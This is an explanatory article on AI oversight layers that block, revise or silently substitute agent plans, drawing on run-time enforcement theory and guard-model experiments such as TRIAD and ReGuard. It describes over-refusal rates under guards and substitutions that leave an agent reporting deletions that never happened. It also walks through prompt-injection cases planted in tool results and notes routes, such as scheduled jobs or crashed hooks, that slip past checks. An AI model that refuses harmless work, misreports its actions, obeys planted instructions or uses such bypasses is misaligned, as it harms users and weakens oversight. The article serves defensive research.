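# AI oversight that rewrites a request or plan instead of blocking it

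## Blocking, revising and rewriting: what an oversight layer can do

An oversight layer is a check between a person and an AI system, or between an AI system's plan and its execution. It is separate from the model doing the work and can step in before a request is answered or an action takes effect. When it detects a risk, the simplest response is to stop the work without replacing it (blocking, or a veto). Two other responses, together called rewriting, let the work continue. The layer can refuse the plan, give a reason and have the AI system write a new one (return for revision), or it can write the replacement itself (substitution). The choice matters a lot for AI agents because their tasks often consist of several harmless steps and one dangerous one.

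### The agent loop and the places for a check

An agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to software tools and run in a loop. Anthropic's *agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The model evaluates a prompt and either answers or requests a tool call, a structured instruction to run something like a database query or an email program. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which evaluates it and again either answers or requests a tool call. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. A quick question might take two or three turns, and a large job can take dozens.

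In an invented example, the owner of a small shop types "clear out the old customer records and email me a summary". The agent queries the customer database and gets 9,000 rows. It takes "old" to mean no order since 2022, which matches 1,840 rows, and prepares one call to delete them and another to send the email. But somebody has added a sentence to the notes field of one customer record, telling anyone who processes the table to send a full copy to a certain address. That sentence is a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in text an agent will read. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its own system with nearly the same case, using department statistics in place of customers.

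The owner's request therefore carries two unrelated risks. One comes from an attacker, and the other comes from the request itself, because the owner never defined "old" and a deletion may be impossible to reverse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives real examples of the second risk, citing deleted files and a production database that a coding agent from the company Replit erased.

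Many agents write a short plan, often called a thought, before each action. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, give the usual notation. At step $t$ the agent writes a plan $p_t$ from the history so far, chooses an action $a_t$ (a tool and its arguments), and receives an observation $o_t$, which joins the history and shapes every later step. The planted note enters the history through $o_t$ and stays there alongside the owner's own words. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend instead that a planner write all the steps before the agent reads any outside text, and that an executor then carry them out. Under that design the note could not add a new step to the shop's job, but it could still end up in the summary email.

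A check can sit at several points along this path. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested safeguards on simulated household robots, distinguishes checks on the request before planning, on the finished plan (plan review) and on each action just before it runs. Earlier checks stop trouble sooner, while later ones can use more specific information. For example, the shop owner's sentence looks fine on its own, but a delete command covering 1,840 rows seems worth reviewing. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a check placed just before the agent's final reply, chosen because it adds little delay and fits easily into existing software, but by then the shop's customer records would be gone.

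Where a check is placed also limits what it can judge. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and found that five bypass every kind of check except one in the operating system's core. Handing a task to a scheduler is one of the five, so an agent that set up the clean-up as a nightly job could escape a check on its tool calls. Crashes can also let actions through. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can attach a checking program to tool calls, but Anthropic warns that if this program crashes, the call goes ahead by default.

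Some checks apply fixed rules. Others use a guard model, which is trained to judge whether an input, an output or a proposed action is safe. Llama Guard, an early and widely used example, sorts chat messages into categories of harm. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) observes that guards built for agents mostly kept to the same two verdicts, safe or unsafe, so when neither fits, the only option is to hand the case to the user.

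### One request, five responses

If the layer blocks the whole request, the records stay intact and nothing leaks, but the owner gets a refusal instead of a summary and either does the job by hand or tries a different wording. If the layer blocks only the delete call, the model can continue. Claude Code returns a rejection message to the model as the tool's result, and according to Anthropic, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking a call inside a loop therefore tends to work like return for revision, even if the designer didn't intend it, although a bare "denied" gives the model very little to revise with.

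Return for revision gives the agent the reason its plan was rejected. The shop's agent might learn that the deletion is irreversible, that "old" is undefined and that the note in the customer record did not come from the owner. It could then write a new plan that moves the 1,840 rows to an archive table, ignores the note and emails the owner a list of what moved. Google uses this response in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that vetoes any action that does not serve the user's stated goal and sends feedback to the planning model, which then revises its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. *OSGuard* (2026) uses the same pattern for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent may retry a flagged tool call up to a set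 limit, after which the layer blocks the call permanently and sends a human an alert with the full history.

Revision takes time, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may still arrive at an unsafe plan after several attempts. Whether a plan is revised or blocked also depends on how a system combines its checks. Kachuee and colleagues allow four outcomes: let the event through, send feedback, ask the user, or block. When checks disagree, the system uses the most restrictive applicable outcome, so a single overcautious check can block a plan that could have been corrected.

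Substitution skips the second round of planning. The layer replaces the shop agent's delete command with one that marks the same rows as archived, and lets it run. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide to building approval screens, gives a working example in which the developer's code changes a file path so that commands run in a sealed-off folder. The model sees the result but "isn't told you changed anything". An agent that asked for a deletion and got back "1,840 rows affected" will quite likely write an email saying that it deleted 1,840 records. An owner who had promised those customers erasure would then wrongly believe that it had happened. Intent drift is the gap between what the user wanted and what gets done after an intervention, and in this case the owner couldn't detect it from the agent's email.

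The same guide also shows the developer's code denying the deletion and telling the model that the user would prefer to compress the files. The result for the files is much the same, but this time the agent knows what happened and can report it.

Rerouting sends the owner's sentence unchanged to a different model, usually a less capable or more cautious one. The replacement model might decline to delete anything, interpret "old" more crudely, or write a thinner summary. The output may not reveal the reason, so an owner who gets a poor result may conclude that the product is poor.

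The layer can also ask a person before the agent acts. *SAFETY SENTRY* makes asking one of three verdicts, alongside executing and refusing, and Del Rosario and colleagues would have an agent pause for human approval before it writes to any production database. Chrome's agent, as Parker describes it, tries to pause for the user before a purchase, a payment or a message. The choice of question matters, because "Allow this action?" is easy to approve without thinking. A specific question, such as "Do you mean customers with no order since 2022, and should they be deleted or archived?", would settle what was unclear.

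Asking the owner questions delays a job they wanted to hand over. There is also some reason to doubt that people look closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, so the finding may not generalize, but a busy shop owner is unlikely to be more careful.

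### What exactly gets changed

"Rewriting" can refer to changes in quite different things, and some of them are much easier to defend than others.

Third-party text is probably the easiest to rewrite. A layer could strip the planted note from the database result before the model reads it, and the owner, who never wrote the note, would lose little. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a developer's check replace a tool's result or the arguments of a proposed action. The check cannot replace the user's prompt, but it can block the prompt or add context alongside it.

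Other systems do change the user's words. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has input checks that can reject a user's message or alter it, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* gives masking sensitive data and rephrasing as examples of alteration. Masking a card number is a mild change, but rephrasing "clear out" as "archive" changes what the user asked for. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system that grades each query for severity. It ends the process at the highest grade and uses a language model to refine the query at the two grades below. In some cases it asks the user to either accept its decision or rewrite the text.

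These are exceptions, since most "rewriting" in agent research changes the agent's thoughts and plans and leaves the user's request alone. Changing the user's own words raises the question of consent most sharply. A plan is the agent's work on the user's behalf, and anyone can check a revised plan against the original request as long as that request survives. That check is lost if the request itself is rewritten. Chrome's critic, for example, approves actions that serve the user's stated goal. If an earlier layer had changed "clear out" to "archive", a critic of that kind would approve archiving, with no record of what the owner actually wanted.

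### Who writes the replacement, who is told, who can undo it

The first of three questions to ask about any such system is who writes the replacement. It might come from the agent, the oversight layer, a developer's fixed rule or the user. Whoever writes it needs to know enough about the task. Parker explains that Chrome's critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so that a malicious page cannot poison it directly. He concedes that this gives the critic less context, but its job is only to approve or reject. A component with so little information would be badly placed to write the shop's new database command.

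The second question is who is told about an intervention. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the model gets the reason when a check denies a tool call, and the user gets it when the check asks for approval. When the check allows the call, the reason goes only to a debugging log. A check can change the command when it asks or allows, so the same substitution can appear on the user's screen for approval or run without any prompt. Another setting replaces the text displayed to the user while the stored transcript keeps the original. Disclosure is also a problem outside coding tools, as with the hidden safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

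The third question is who can undo the change. The owner can restore archived rows but cannot unsend an email. Undoing a change also depends on the second question, because people have to know about a substitution to reverse it, and on someone having kept the original. Chrome shows a running log of the agent's steps and lets the user pause or take over at any time, which helps with the remaining steps but does not reverse those already taken.

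A rewritten action also needs to be checked again. In Claude Code's more autonomous mode, a reviewer on Anthropic's servers examines tool calls. If a developer's check changes a call after that review, the software can deny the call because the reviewer approved a different version. The model can then submit the changed call for a new review.

### How to measure whether it worked

Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Task success rate is the share of cases in which the system completes the user's legitimate task. Refusal rate is the share in which the system declines to act. A high refusal rate is appropriate for requests that are entirely harmful, but refusing harmless requests is over-refusal. Wang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of safe instructions that a check wrongly intercepts.

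An attack that gets past a guard does not always cause harm. In the robot tests, one version of Llama Guard let 40 percent of attacks through on average, but only about 20 percent ended in the physical hazard, because the robot did not always carry out the instruction successfully.

Suppose 100 shop owners make the request with the planted note in the database, and 100 more make it with a clean database. The numbers below are invented.

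| Measure | No check | Blocks whatever looks suspicious | Returns suspicious plans for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds (of 100 with the note) | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| Owner's task gets done (same 100) | 70 | 1 | 65 |
| System refuses (same 100) | 2 | 95 | 12 |
| False positives (of 100 clean) | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The blocking system scores lower on attack success, 4 against 8, but it finished the job for only one owner in a hundred. Attack success alone is a poor measure because a system that did nothing would score zero. The false positives are the same in the two right-hand columns, but their effects differ. A blocked owner gets nothing, while an owner whose agent has to revise a harmless plan may lose only some time.

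The blocking column describes what can happen in practice. Sun and colleagues, whose TRIAD system sends flagged plans back to the agent, tested one version with an older guard model on attacks planted in tool results. The attack success rate fell from 99.49 percent without protection to 4.24 percent, but the system refused in 94.63 percent of cases and completed the user's task in only 0.59 percent.

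Kachuee and colleagues guard against this by building usefulness into the goal itself. They look for the lowest attack success rate among systems whose task success stays above a floor:

$$\min \ \mathrm{ASR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad U \geq \underline{U}$$

Here $U$ is task success, and the floor $\underline{U}$ is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the same agent with no protection. Their $U$ is measured on cases without an attack, whereas Sun and colleagues measure whether the user's task is still completed during an attack, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

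Intent drift is harder to count. *AgentTether* (2026) has a measure by that name. It turns the current intent and the proposed action into numerical representations of their meaning and scores how far apart they are, with the tightest limits on destructive actions. But its "intent" includes repair guidance that the system has added to the user's goal. If that guidance said to archive, archiving would score as closer to the intent than it was to the owner's request. Ordinary measures can miss the problem altogether. A grader who checks only that the old records have left the active table and that an email has arrived would mark the silent substitution as a success, even though the summary was false.

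## What formal theory says rewriting can enforce that blocking cannot

Computer scientists studied programs that supervise other programs long before language models could act as agents. In this field, called run-time enforcement, they model a running program as a sequence of actions and work out which rules a monitor can guarantee if it sees each action before it takes effect. A monitor that can edit the sequence can enforce some rules that a monitor that can only stop the program cannot, though this advantage is smaller for AI agents than one might expect.

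### From halting a program to editing it

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider made the first major attempt to define which rules a monitor can enforce. His monitor examines a program's actions one at a time and halts the program just before an action that would break the rule. It can consider everything the program has done so far, but it can only respond by halting the program.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) treated the monitor as an editor. The program proposes a sequence of actions, and the outside world sees only the monitor's output, which may differ. They defined four kinds of automata. A truncation automaton, like Schneider's monitor, either passes an action on or halts the program. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton cannot drop single actions, but it can add its own before passing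 the current one on or halting the program. An edit automaton can do all of these things, so it can replace an action by dropping it and inserting another.

In an example adapted from theirs, the shop owner's agent always locks the customer table, deletes up to two batches of records, unlocks the table and emails a summary. The rule allows one deletion per run and requires the agent to unlock any table it locks. The agent proposes *lock, delete, delete, unlock, email*.

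| Machine | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | lock, delete | Halts at the second deletion and leaves the table locked, which breaks the rule |
| Suppression | lock, delete, unlock, email | Drops the second deletion |
| Insertion | lock, delete, unlock | Adds an unlock and then halts, so no email goes out |
| Edit | lock, delete, archive, unlock, email | Archives the second batch instead of deleting it |

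The last three outputs all obey the rule, but they give the owner quite different results. The suppression automaton also relies on the agent to send the unlock, because it cannot add one itself.

The edit automaton's output is an example of substitution. The theory has no direct equivalent of return for revision, because the program never learns that the monitor changed anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that use tools, points to mandatory-results automata, a later design that also models the results that actions return.

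### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues set two conditions for an enforcer. Soundness means that its output always obeys the rule. Transparency means that if the program's own sequence already obeys the rule, the enforcer preserves its meaning. Let $\sigma$ be the proposed sequence, $E(\sigma)$ the enforcer's output, and $P$ a test that is true when a sequence obeys the rule:

$$\text{Soundness: } P(E(\sigma)) \text{ for every } \sigma$$

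$$\text{Transparency: if } P(\sigma) \text{, then } E(\sigma) \cong \sigma$$

The symbol $\cong$ stands for "means the same as", and whoever models the system has to define it. In some systems, for example, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter.

Transparency in this sense means that the enforcer is unnoticeable when the program behaves well. It does not require telling users about an intervention, so an enforcer that secretly rewrote every bad request could still satisfy both conditions.

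Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The theory assumes that doing nothing breaks no rule, so an enforcer that never outputs anything is sound for every rule, just as a guard that refuses everything gets a perfect score on attack tests. Transparency rules out such an enforcer because it would also suppress runs that obey the rule. A guard that blocks a harmless plan is not transparent, but one that sends the plan back may be if the agent returns an equivalent plan.

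### Which rules need an editor

Some rules are impossible to repair once broken. If customer records must never leave the company, nothing the agent does after a leak can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties:

$$\text{if } P(\sigma) \text{ is false, then } P(\sigma') \text{ is false for every } \sigma' \text{ that extends } \sigma$$

Other rules require something to happen eventually. If the agent must unlock every table it locks, a run that ends with a locked table breaks the rule, but one more action could fix it. Such a rule is a liveness property, meaning that any unfinished run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Many practical rules combine the two kinds. If the agent must unlock the table within ten steps, it can still comply after eight steps but not after eleven.

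A halting monitor has no good way to enforce the unlocking rule. If it lets the lock action through, the agent might stop there and leave the table locked, but if it halts the agent, it may cut off a run that was about to unlock the table. An edit automaton can hold back the lock action until the agent tries to unlock the table, then release both actions.

Ligatti and colleagues turned this trick into a general proof. Their edit automaton holds back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases what it has held. A run that obeys the rule comes out intact, and any other run is cut to its longest opening portion that obeys it. An edit automaton can therefore enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single finite run. The proof covers only runs that end, so it excludes some obligations, such as the requirement that a program eventually finish.

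The two intermediate machines, suppression and insertion automata, can each enforce a rule that the other cannot. In one example, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one counts as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton can enforce this rule by dropping the first login and waiting for the second, but an insertion automaton cannot. In another example, San Francisco cable car passengers must show a ticket to the driver or conductor, before or after boarding. An insertion automaton can add "show ticket to driver" just before boarding, which does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket again later. A suppression automaton cannot enforce this rule. Neither machine can enforce a market's rule that customers who take apples must pay for them, before or after taking them. An edit automaton can, by holding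 back whichever action comes first until the other occurs.

But this only works if the program can continue while the enforcer holds its actions back. Ligatti and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, precise enforcement, under which each action in an acceptable run must pass before the program proposes the next. Under this standard, if the program could do anything at all, the four machines enforce exactly the same rules, the safety properties. This is because, when a run breaks the rule but a later action could fix it, the enforcer has to change something immediately in case the run ends there. If the fix then arrives, the enforcer has already altered a run that turned out to be acceptable.

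Ligatti and colleagues argue that the stricter standard is usually the right one for interactive applications in which an action must return a value before the program continues. The agent loop fits this description well. The shop's agent cannot choose which rows to delete until its query has returned them, so an enforcer cannot hold the query back until the job is finished.

Editing regains some of its advantage if the enforcer knows more about what the agent will do. In the locking example, the agent always followed the same basic routine, so the suppression automaton could enforce a rule that the truncation automaton could not. It also helps if a planner writes all its steps in advance, as Del Rosario and colleagues recommend, because a reviewer can then edit the whole plan before anything runs. Even then, details such as which rows to delete may depend on results that the reviewer hasn't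 seen.

For an agent that acts one step at a time, then, the main case for rewriting is that more of the work gets done, not that more rules can be enforced. A halting monitor and an editing monitor can both keep customer records inside the company. But if one step in a ten-step task would leak them, the editing monitor can drop that step and let the other nine finish. The theorems don't measure this benefit because they cover only which rules can be enforced.

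### What happens to a bad run

The two conditions barely constrain how a bad run is repaired, which is the case that matters most in practice. Soundness requires only that the repaired run be acceptable, and transparency applies only to good runs, so the repair need not have any connection to what the program was meant to do.

Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, came across this gap when they tried, as an exercise, to use the general theorem to prove that the apple-market automaton enforced its rule. They failed, and found that Ligatti and colleagues had drawn a different kind of automaton from the one their proof constructs. Both automata enforce the rule, but they repair violations differently.

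In one of Bielova and Massacci's test sequences, a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two. From the English description of the rule, they expected a warning in place of the first apple, followed by the browsing and the valid purchase. The drawn automaton gives the warning and completes the purchase but drops the browsing. The automaton from the proof outputs nothing, so the customer loses a valid purchase because of an earlier mistake. They write that the only fix available in theory is "amputation".

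The English rule was also less clear than it looked. They marked three of the 15 sequences they worked through as unclear. For example, if a customer pays for one apple, browses, then pays for two and takes two, the customer might still take the first apple later, or the enforcer might be meant to drop the first payment.

Bielova and Massacci (2012) later offered a partial solution for runs made up of repeated rounds. Their enforcer removes the bad rounds and keeps the good ones, which would suit an agent processing a batch of similar invoices better than one carrying out a single connected plan.

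An enforcer has a great deal of freedom to choose a bad repair. *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) considers a program that opens and closes several files but never closes the last one. An enforcer could add the missing close, but it could also delete every proper file operation or replace the whole run with an unrelated acceptable one. Similarly, an enforcer could meet both conditions by answering the shop owner's risky request with a weather forecast.

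One remedy is to prefer small changes. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002), an early version of the theory, ranked enforcers that accept the same sequences by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions separating input from output. But edit distance gives every change the same weight, so replacing "delete" with "archive" counts the same as replacing the owner's email address with a stranger's.

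Taleb and colleagues instead let the designer say which repairs are better. Their system generates every change the enforcer may make, discards the results that break the rule and ranks the rest by the designer's preferences. Suppose a program reads a secret file and then tries to send data over the network, which the rule allows only after a log entry. The enforcer could halt the program, drop the read, drop the send or add the log entry. All four repairs obey the rule, but only the last keeps both actions. The ranking makes such choices explicit, though someone still has to know what the user would prefer.

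### Safety filters and the harm of stopping

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer cars and aircraft, have a more definite answer to how much a bad action should change. A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine and overrides actions that would lead to failure. In a common version, it picks the safe action closest to the proposed one:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{task}} \rVert^{2} \quad \text{subject to } u \text{ keeping the system in its safe set}$$

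Here $u_{\text{task}}$ is the proposed action, such as a steering angle, and the safe set contains every state from which the system can still avoid failure. Closeness is easy to define because steering angles are numbers.

The safe set matters because a system can be in danger well before it breaks any rule. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem as actions that look acceptable now but lead to states where catastrophe is unavoidable. For example, a fast car close to an obstacle may already be unable to avoid hitting it.

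Schneider's monitor is useful because a halted program usually does no further harm, but Bauer and colleagues noted that a monitor cannot halt the passage of time. If an AI system refuses to steer a moving car towards safety, the refusal may not prevent a crash, because the car keeps moving towards an obstacle in its path.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied this idea to language-model agents. Their guardrail has a monitor that judges whether a proposed action leaves a way to stay safe, and a fallback policy that supplies another action if it does not. Both come from one calculation:

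$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the world state $s_t$ is from failure, and it is negative once failure has occurred. The inner minimum is the smallest margin from failure under a way of acting $\pi$, and the outer maximum is the largest such margin any way of acting can achieve. The agent receives information about the world only as text, so the calculation starts from its internal representation $z$. If $V(z)$ is negative, nothing the agent does can prevent failure.

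Pandya and colleagues call this filter "least-restrictive" because it intervenes only when safety requires it. When it intervenes, it switches to the fallback policy, regardless of how far that departs from the original action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) similarly compares three filter designs by the situations in which each stays inactive. A filter can therefore intervene rarely but make large changes when it does, which matters to users whose requests trigger it.

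### Testing a guardrail that recovers

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a small version of Meta's Llama model with one billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes, such as collisions, instead of on labels for safe and unsafe text.

The first test was to drive a simulated car past obstacles using only text descriptions of its surroundings. When Pandya and colleagues let ReGuard do all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs. A comparison system that had access to the simulator's true state did so in 85.2 percent, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal and no special training, did so in 39.5 percent.

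ReGuard then supervised three other Llama models, intervening only when its monitor predicted failure. The main comparison was a Llama Guard-style classifier, retrained for driving, that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. Its success rate was no higher than with no guard, while ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

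Pandya and colleagues also paired the stop-only classifier with a separate recovery policy. One such policy had reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs on its own, yet adding it to the classifier barely helped. The classifier had learned only to recognize whether the next action would cause a crash, so it flagged danger too late for any recovery. This seems like the most useful result for designers of other oversight layers, since an obvious way to build a rewriting system is to attach a rewriter to an existing guard model.

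ReGuard's own monitor was too optimistic. It correctly flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which its fallback policy went on to fail.

The second test used a shopping agent with a $50 budget, a full cart and time to remove only a few items before checkout. ReGuard kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training. An unguarded Llama model did so for five. With only eight carts, these differences are weak evidence.

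The test measured only the cart's total, not whether the agent kept the items the shopper wanted most. One cart held seven items costing $469.89, and the agent could remove at most five. ReGuard kept two items costing $40.94 together, but three other pairs would also have fit the budget. A shopper who most wanted the $34 item would have lost it, and the run would still have counted as a success. Bielova and Massacci's objection applies here too, because the repair satisfies the rule but may not give the shopper what they wanted.

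In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. With its warnings, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. For a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this test shows that it could phrase advice persuasively but gives little evidence that it could work out the right advice.

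The method needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and each guardrail handles one fixed definition of safety. A simulator can detect a crash or an overspent budget, but it would be much harder to build one that could determine whether the shop owner wanted the old records archived or erased.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Some guarantees carry over to language-model agents when the actions are formal. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about the order of calls. If a call would break a rule, the system returns it for revision by asking the model for another, and after a set number of attempts it gives an error. The paper proves soundness, meaning that if the history of calls complies with the rules, it will still comply after any call the system accepts. The proof does not cover whether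 the new call does what the user wanted.

Guarantees are also possible for text if the rule is narrow enough. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) proves an exact result for a filter that withholds parts of a model's answer as it appears, but the filter only matches strings of characters and does not judge their meaning. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), an enforcer replaces the model's stated conclusion with one computed from the verified output of a logic solver. The paper proves that a sound enforcer exists exactly when the right answer can be computed from that output.

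Soundness depends on a test of whether a plan obeys the rule. No computation provides that test for a request like "clear out the old customer records", because a guard model can only estimate whether a plan deletes something the owner needs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that no existing method is sound, complete and scalable while also accounting for meaning and preserving usefulness.

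Transparency is harder still, because it needs a definition of "means the same as". Ligatti and colleagues require that relation to be transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, A must mean the same as C. Similarity between sentences isn't transitive. "Clear out the old records" is close to "tidy up the old records", which is close to "move the old records to an archive", but an owner who wants the records erased would reject the last one. A layer that accepts any rewrite above some similarity score could therefore approve several small changes in a row and end up with a different task.

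Keeping edits small does not solve this, because an edit's length is a poor guide to its effect. *Human-AI Safety* describes a hypothetical AI system whose advice on heating food needs a small correction to specify a microwave-safe bowl, which almost any user would welcome. Adding "not" to an instruction is just as small an edit, but it reverses the meaning. Thought-Aligner, a model trained to make minimal edits to an agent's written thoughts, faces the same difficulty.

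Whether two instructions are equivalent can also depend on facts that appear in neither, such as a shop owner's promise to erase customers' data. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar limit even in formal systems, where a monitor may be unable to enforce a rule that depends on information hidden from it. Comparing the two instructions would not reveal the promise, but an oversight layer could learn about it by asking the owner.

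## Agent experiments that send a flagged plan back for revision

Enforcement theory has no direct equivalent of returning a plan for revision, so the evidence comes from experiments in which a guard model checks agents' steps as they work through test tasks. In the most detailed of these, revision let agents finish much more of the user's work during an attack, but somewhat more attacks succeeded. Few of the experiments included a matching system that only blocked, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from revision.

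### How TRIAD revises a plan

Sun and colleagues' system, TRIAD, checks an agent before every tool call. Its guard model, Tri-Guard, reads the user's task, the history so far, the available tools, and the plan and action the agent has just proposed. It writes a short analysis and ends with one of three decisions. "Proceed" lets the action run. "Refuse" tells the agent to stop using tools and explain to the user why it can't comply. "Update" returns the analysis to the agent, which then proposes something else for the same step.

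The analysis covers the user's goal, the flaw in the agent's reasoning, the likely effect of the proposed action, whether that effect serves the goal, and any suspicious instructions in earlier tool results. Tri-Guard can suggest a safer alternative, but the agent writes the new plan.

In one test run, a user asks for a review of a merger's legal implications. The agent calls a document review tool, and the result ends with a planted instruction to open an unrelated client's records. The agent proposes to open them. Tri-Guard returns "update" with an explanation that the instruction came from the tool result and has nothing to do with the merger. The agent runs a compliance check instead and finishes the review.

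Tri-Guard also checks each revised plan. It can send back at most three plans at each step, and if it still hasn't approved one, the run ends without the action. Of 1,885 updates in the tests, 93.4 percent were settled at the next check and 2.5 percent reached the limit.

Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. They collected 5,288 tasks, had agents attempt them, and labelled each run by the type of task and what the agent did. They labelled harmless runs "proceed" and runs on harmful requests "refuse". Runs in which the agent followed a planted instruction got "update", because the user's own task was still legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then wrote an analysis and a decision for each run. The researchers discarded any decision that disagreed with the label and trained Tri-Guard to imitate the remaining outputs.

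### Results with four agents

The main test used Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and aerospace. Sun and colleagues paired 51 user tasks with 40 attacker instructions, for a total of 2,040 cases. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool even once. The user's task counts as complete only if the agent calls all the tools it needs, typically two, in the right order.

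They also tried other guard models in place of Tri-Guard, including Qwen3.5-9B without the extra training and TS-Guard, which comes from *ToolSafe* (2026), an earlier system that returns feedback to the agent. The table covers attacks that plant instructions in tool results. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the task success rate, in percent.

| Agent | No guard | TRIAD with TS-Guard | TRIAD with untrained Qwen3.5-9B | TRIAD with Tri-Guard |
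|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.49 / 1.57 | 4.24 / 0.59 | 4.75 / 4.80 | 6.05 / 61.59 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.17 / 57.72 | 4.38 / 30.61 | 6.18 / 39.34 | 7.70 / 75.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.72 / 36.39 | 4.00 / 13.21 | 4.46 / 13.14 | 6.08 / 81.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.43 / 70.42 | 3.50 / 52.28 | 6.23 / 48.82 | 11.37 / 72.75 |
| Average | 68.95 / 41.53 | 4.03 / 24.17 | 5.40 / 26.53 | 7.80 / 72.68 |

On average, Tri-Guard cut attack success from 68.95 to 7.80 percent and raised task success from 41.53 to 72.68 percent. Task success can rise above the unguarded level because an agent that follows the planted instruction to drop the user's task usually fails that task.

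The difference between the two guard models is largest for Qwen3-32B. This agent finished almost none of the users' tasks with TS-Guard, the older guard model, and 61.59 percent with Tri-Guard, though slightly more attacks succeeded with Tri-Guard.

Tri-Guard added only about two points to GPT-5.1's task completion rate, because the model already resisted most attacks and finished 70.42 percent of the tasks without any guard. With GPT-5.1, Tri-Guard also let through more than three times as many attacks as TS-Guard. Agents that are already hard to fool have less to gain from revision. Models have improved since these four came out, so the averages may overstate what TRIAD would add to a current agent.

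Sun and colleagues report that Tri-Guard let more attacks succeed than its own untrained base model did, 7.80 percent against 5.40 percent averaged over the four agents. They describe the trade-off as double-edged, since a guard that learns to save more plans will also approve some it should have stopped.

Revision also takes time. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average step took 1.88 seconds without TRIAD and 6.98 seconds with it, and the slowest took 27.54 seconds. A ten-step job would take about 50 seconds longer. That seems acceptable for a task that runs unattended, but less so for a live conversation.

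The "update" option did not prevent over-refusal either. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a separate benchmark, the four agents refused at most 4 percent of the time without a guard and between 12.5 and 19.3 percent of the time with Tri-Guard.

### How fair is the comparison with blocking?

Qwen3-32B could have revised its plans under TS-Guard but nearly always refused, so its result isn't quite a test of blocking against revision. Tri-Guard was the only guard trained to choose among the three decisions. For the others, including TS-Guard, TRIAD used a different message, which told the agent that its action had been flagged, that the feedback didn't specify how serious the problem was, and that it should either refuse or revise.

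With the same guard, GPT-5.1 refused in only 5.49 percent of cases and finished 52.28 percent of the tasks. Much of the gap in the headline comparison therefore seems to come from how a particular agent reacts to a vague warning.

A separate test of TS-Guard supports this reading. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that TS-Guard correctly judged 94.4 percent of safe actions and 74.7 percent of unsafe ones. TS-Guard is therefore more likely to miss an attack than to flag harmless work, and overcaution is probably not the main reason for so many refusals.

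The untrained Qwen3.5-9B is a better comparison, because it could choose among the same three decisions as Tri-Guard. It tended to refuse where Tri-Guard would update, and average task success was 26.53 percent with the untrained model and 72.68 percent with Tri-Guard. This is good evidence that a guard needs to learn when a plan is worth revising. But training may also have improved the explanations, and Sun and colleagues did not run the obvious control, in which Tri-Guard flags the same plans and TRIAD blocks them.

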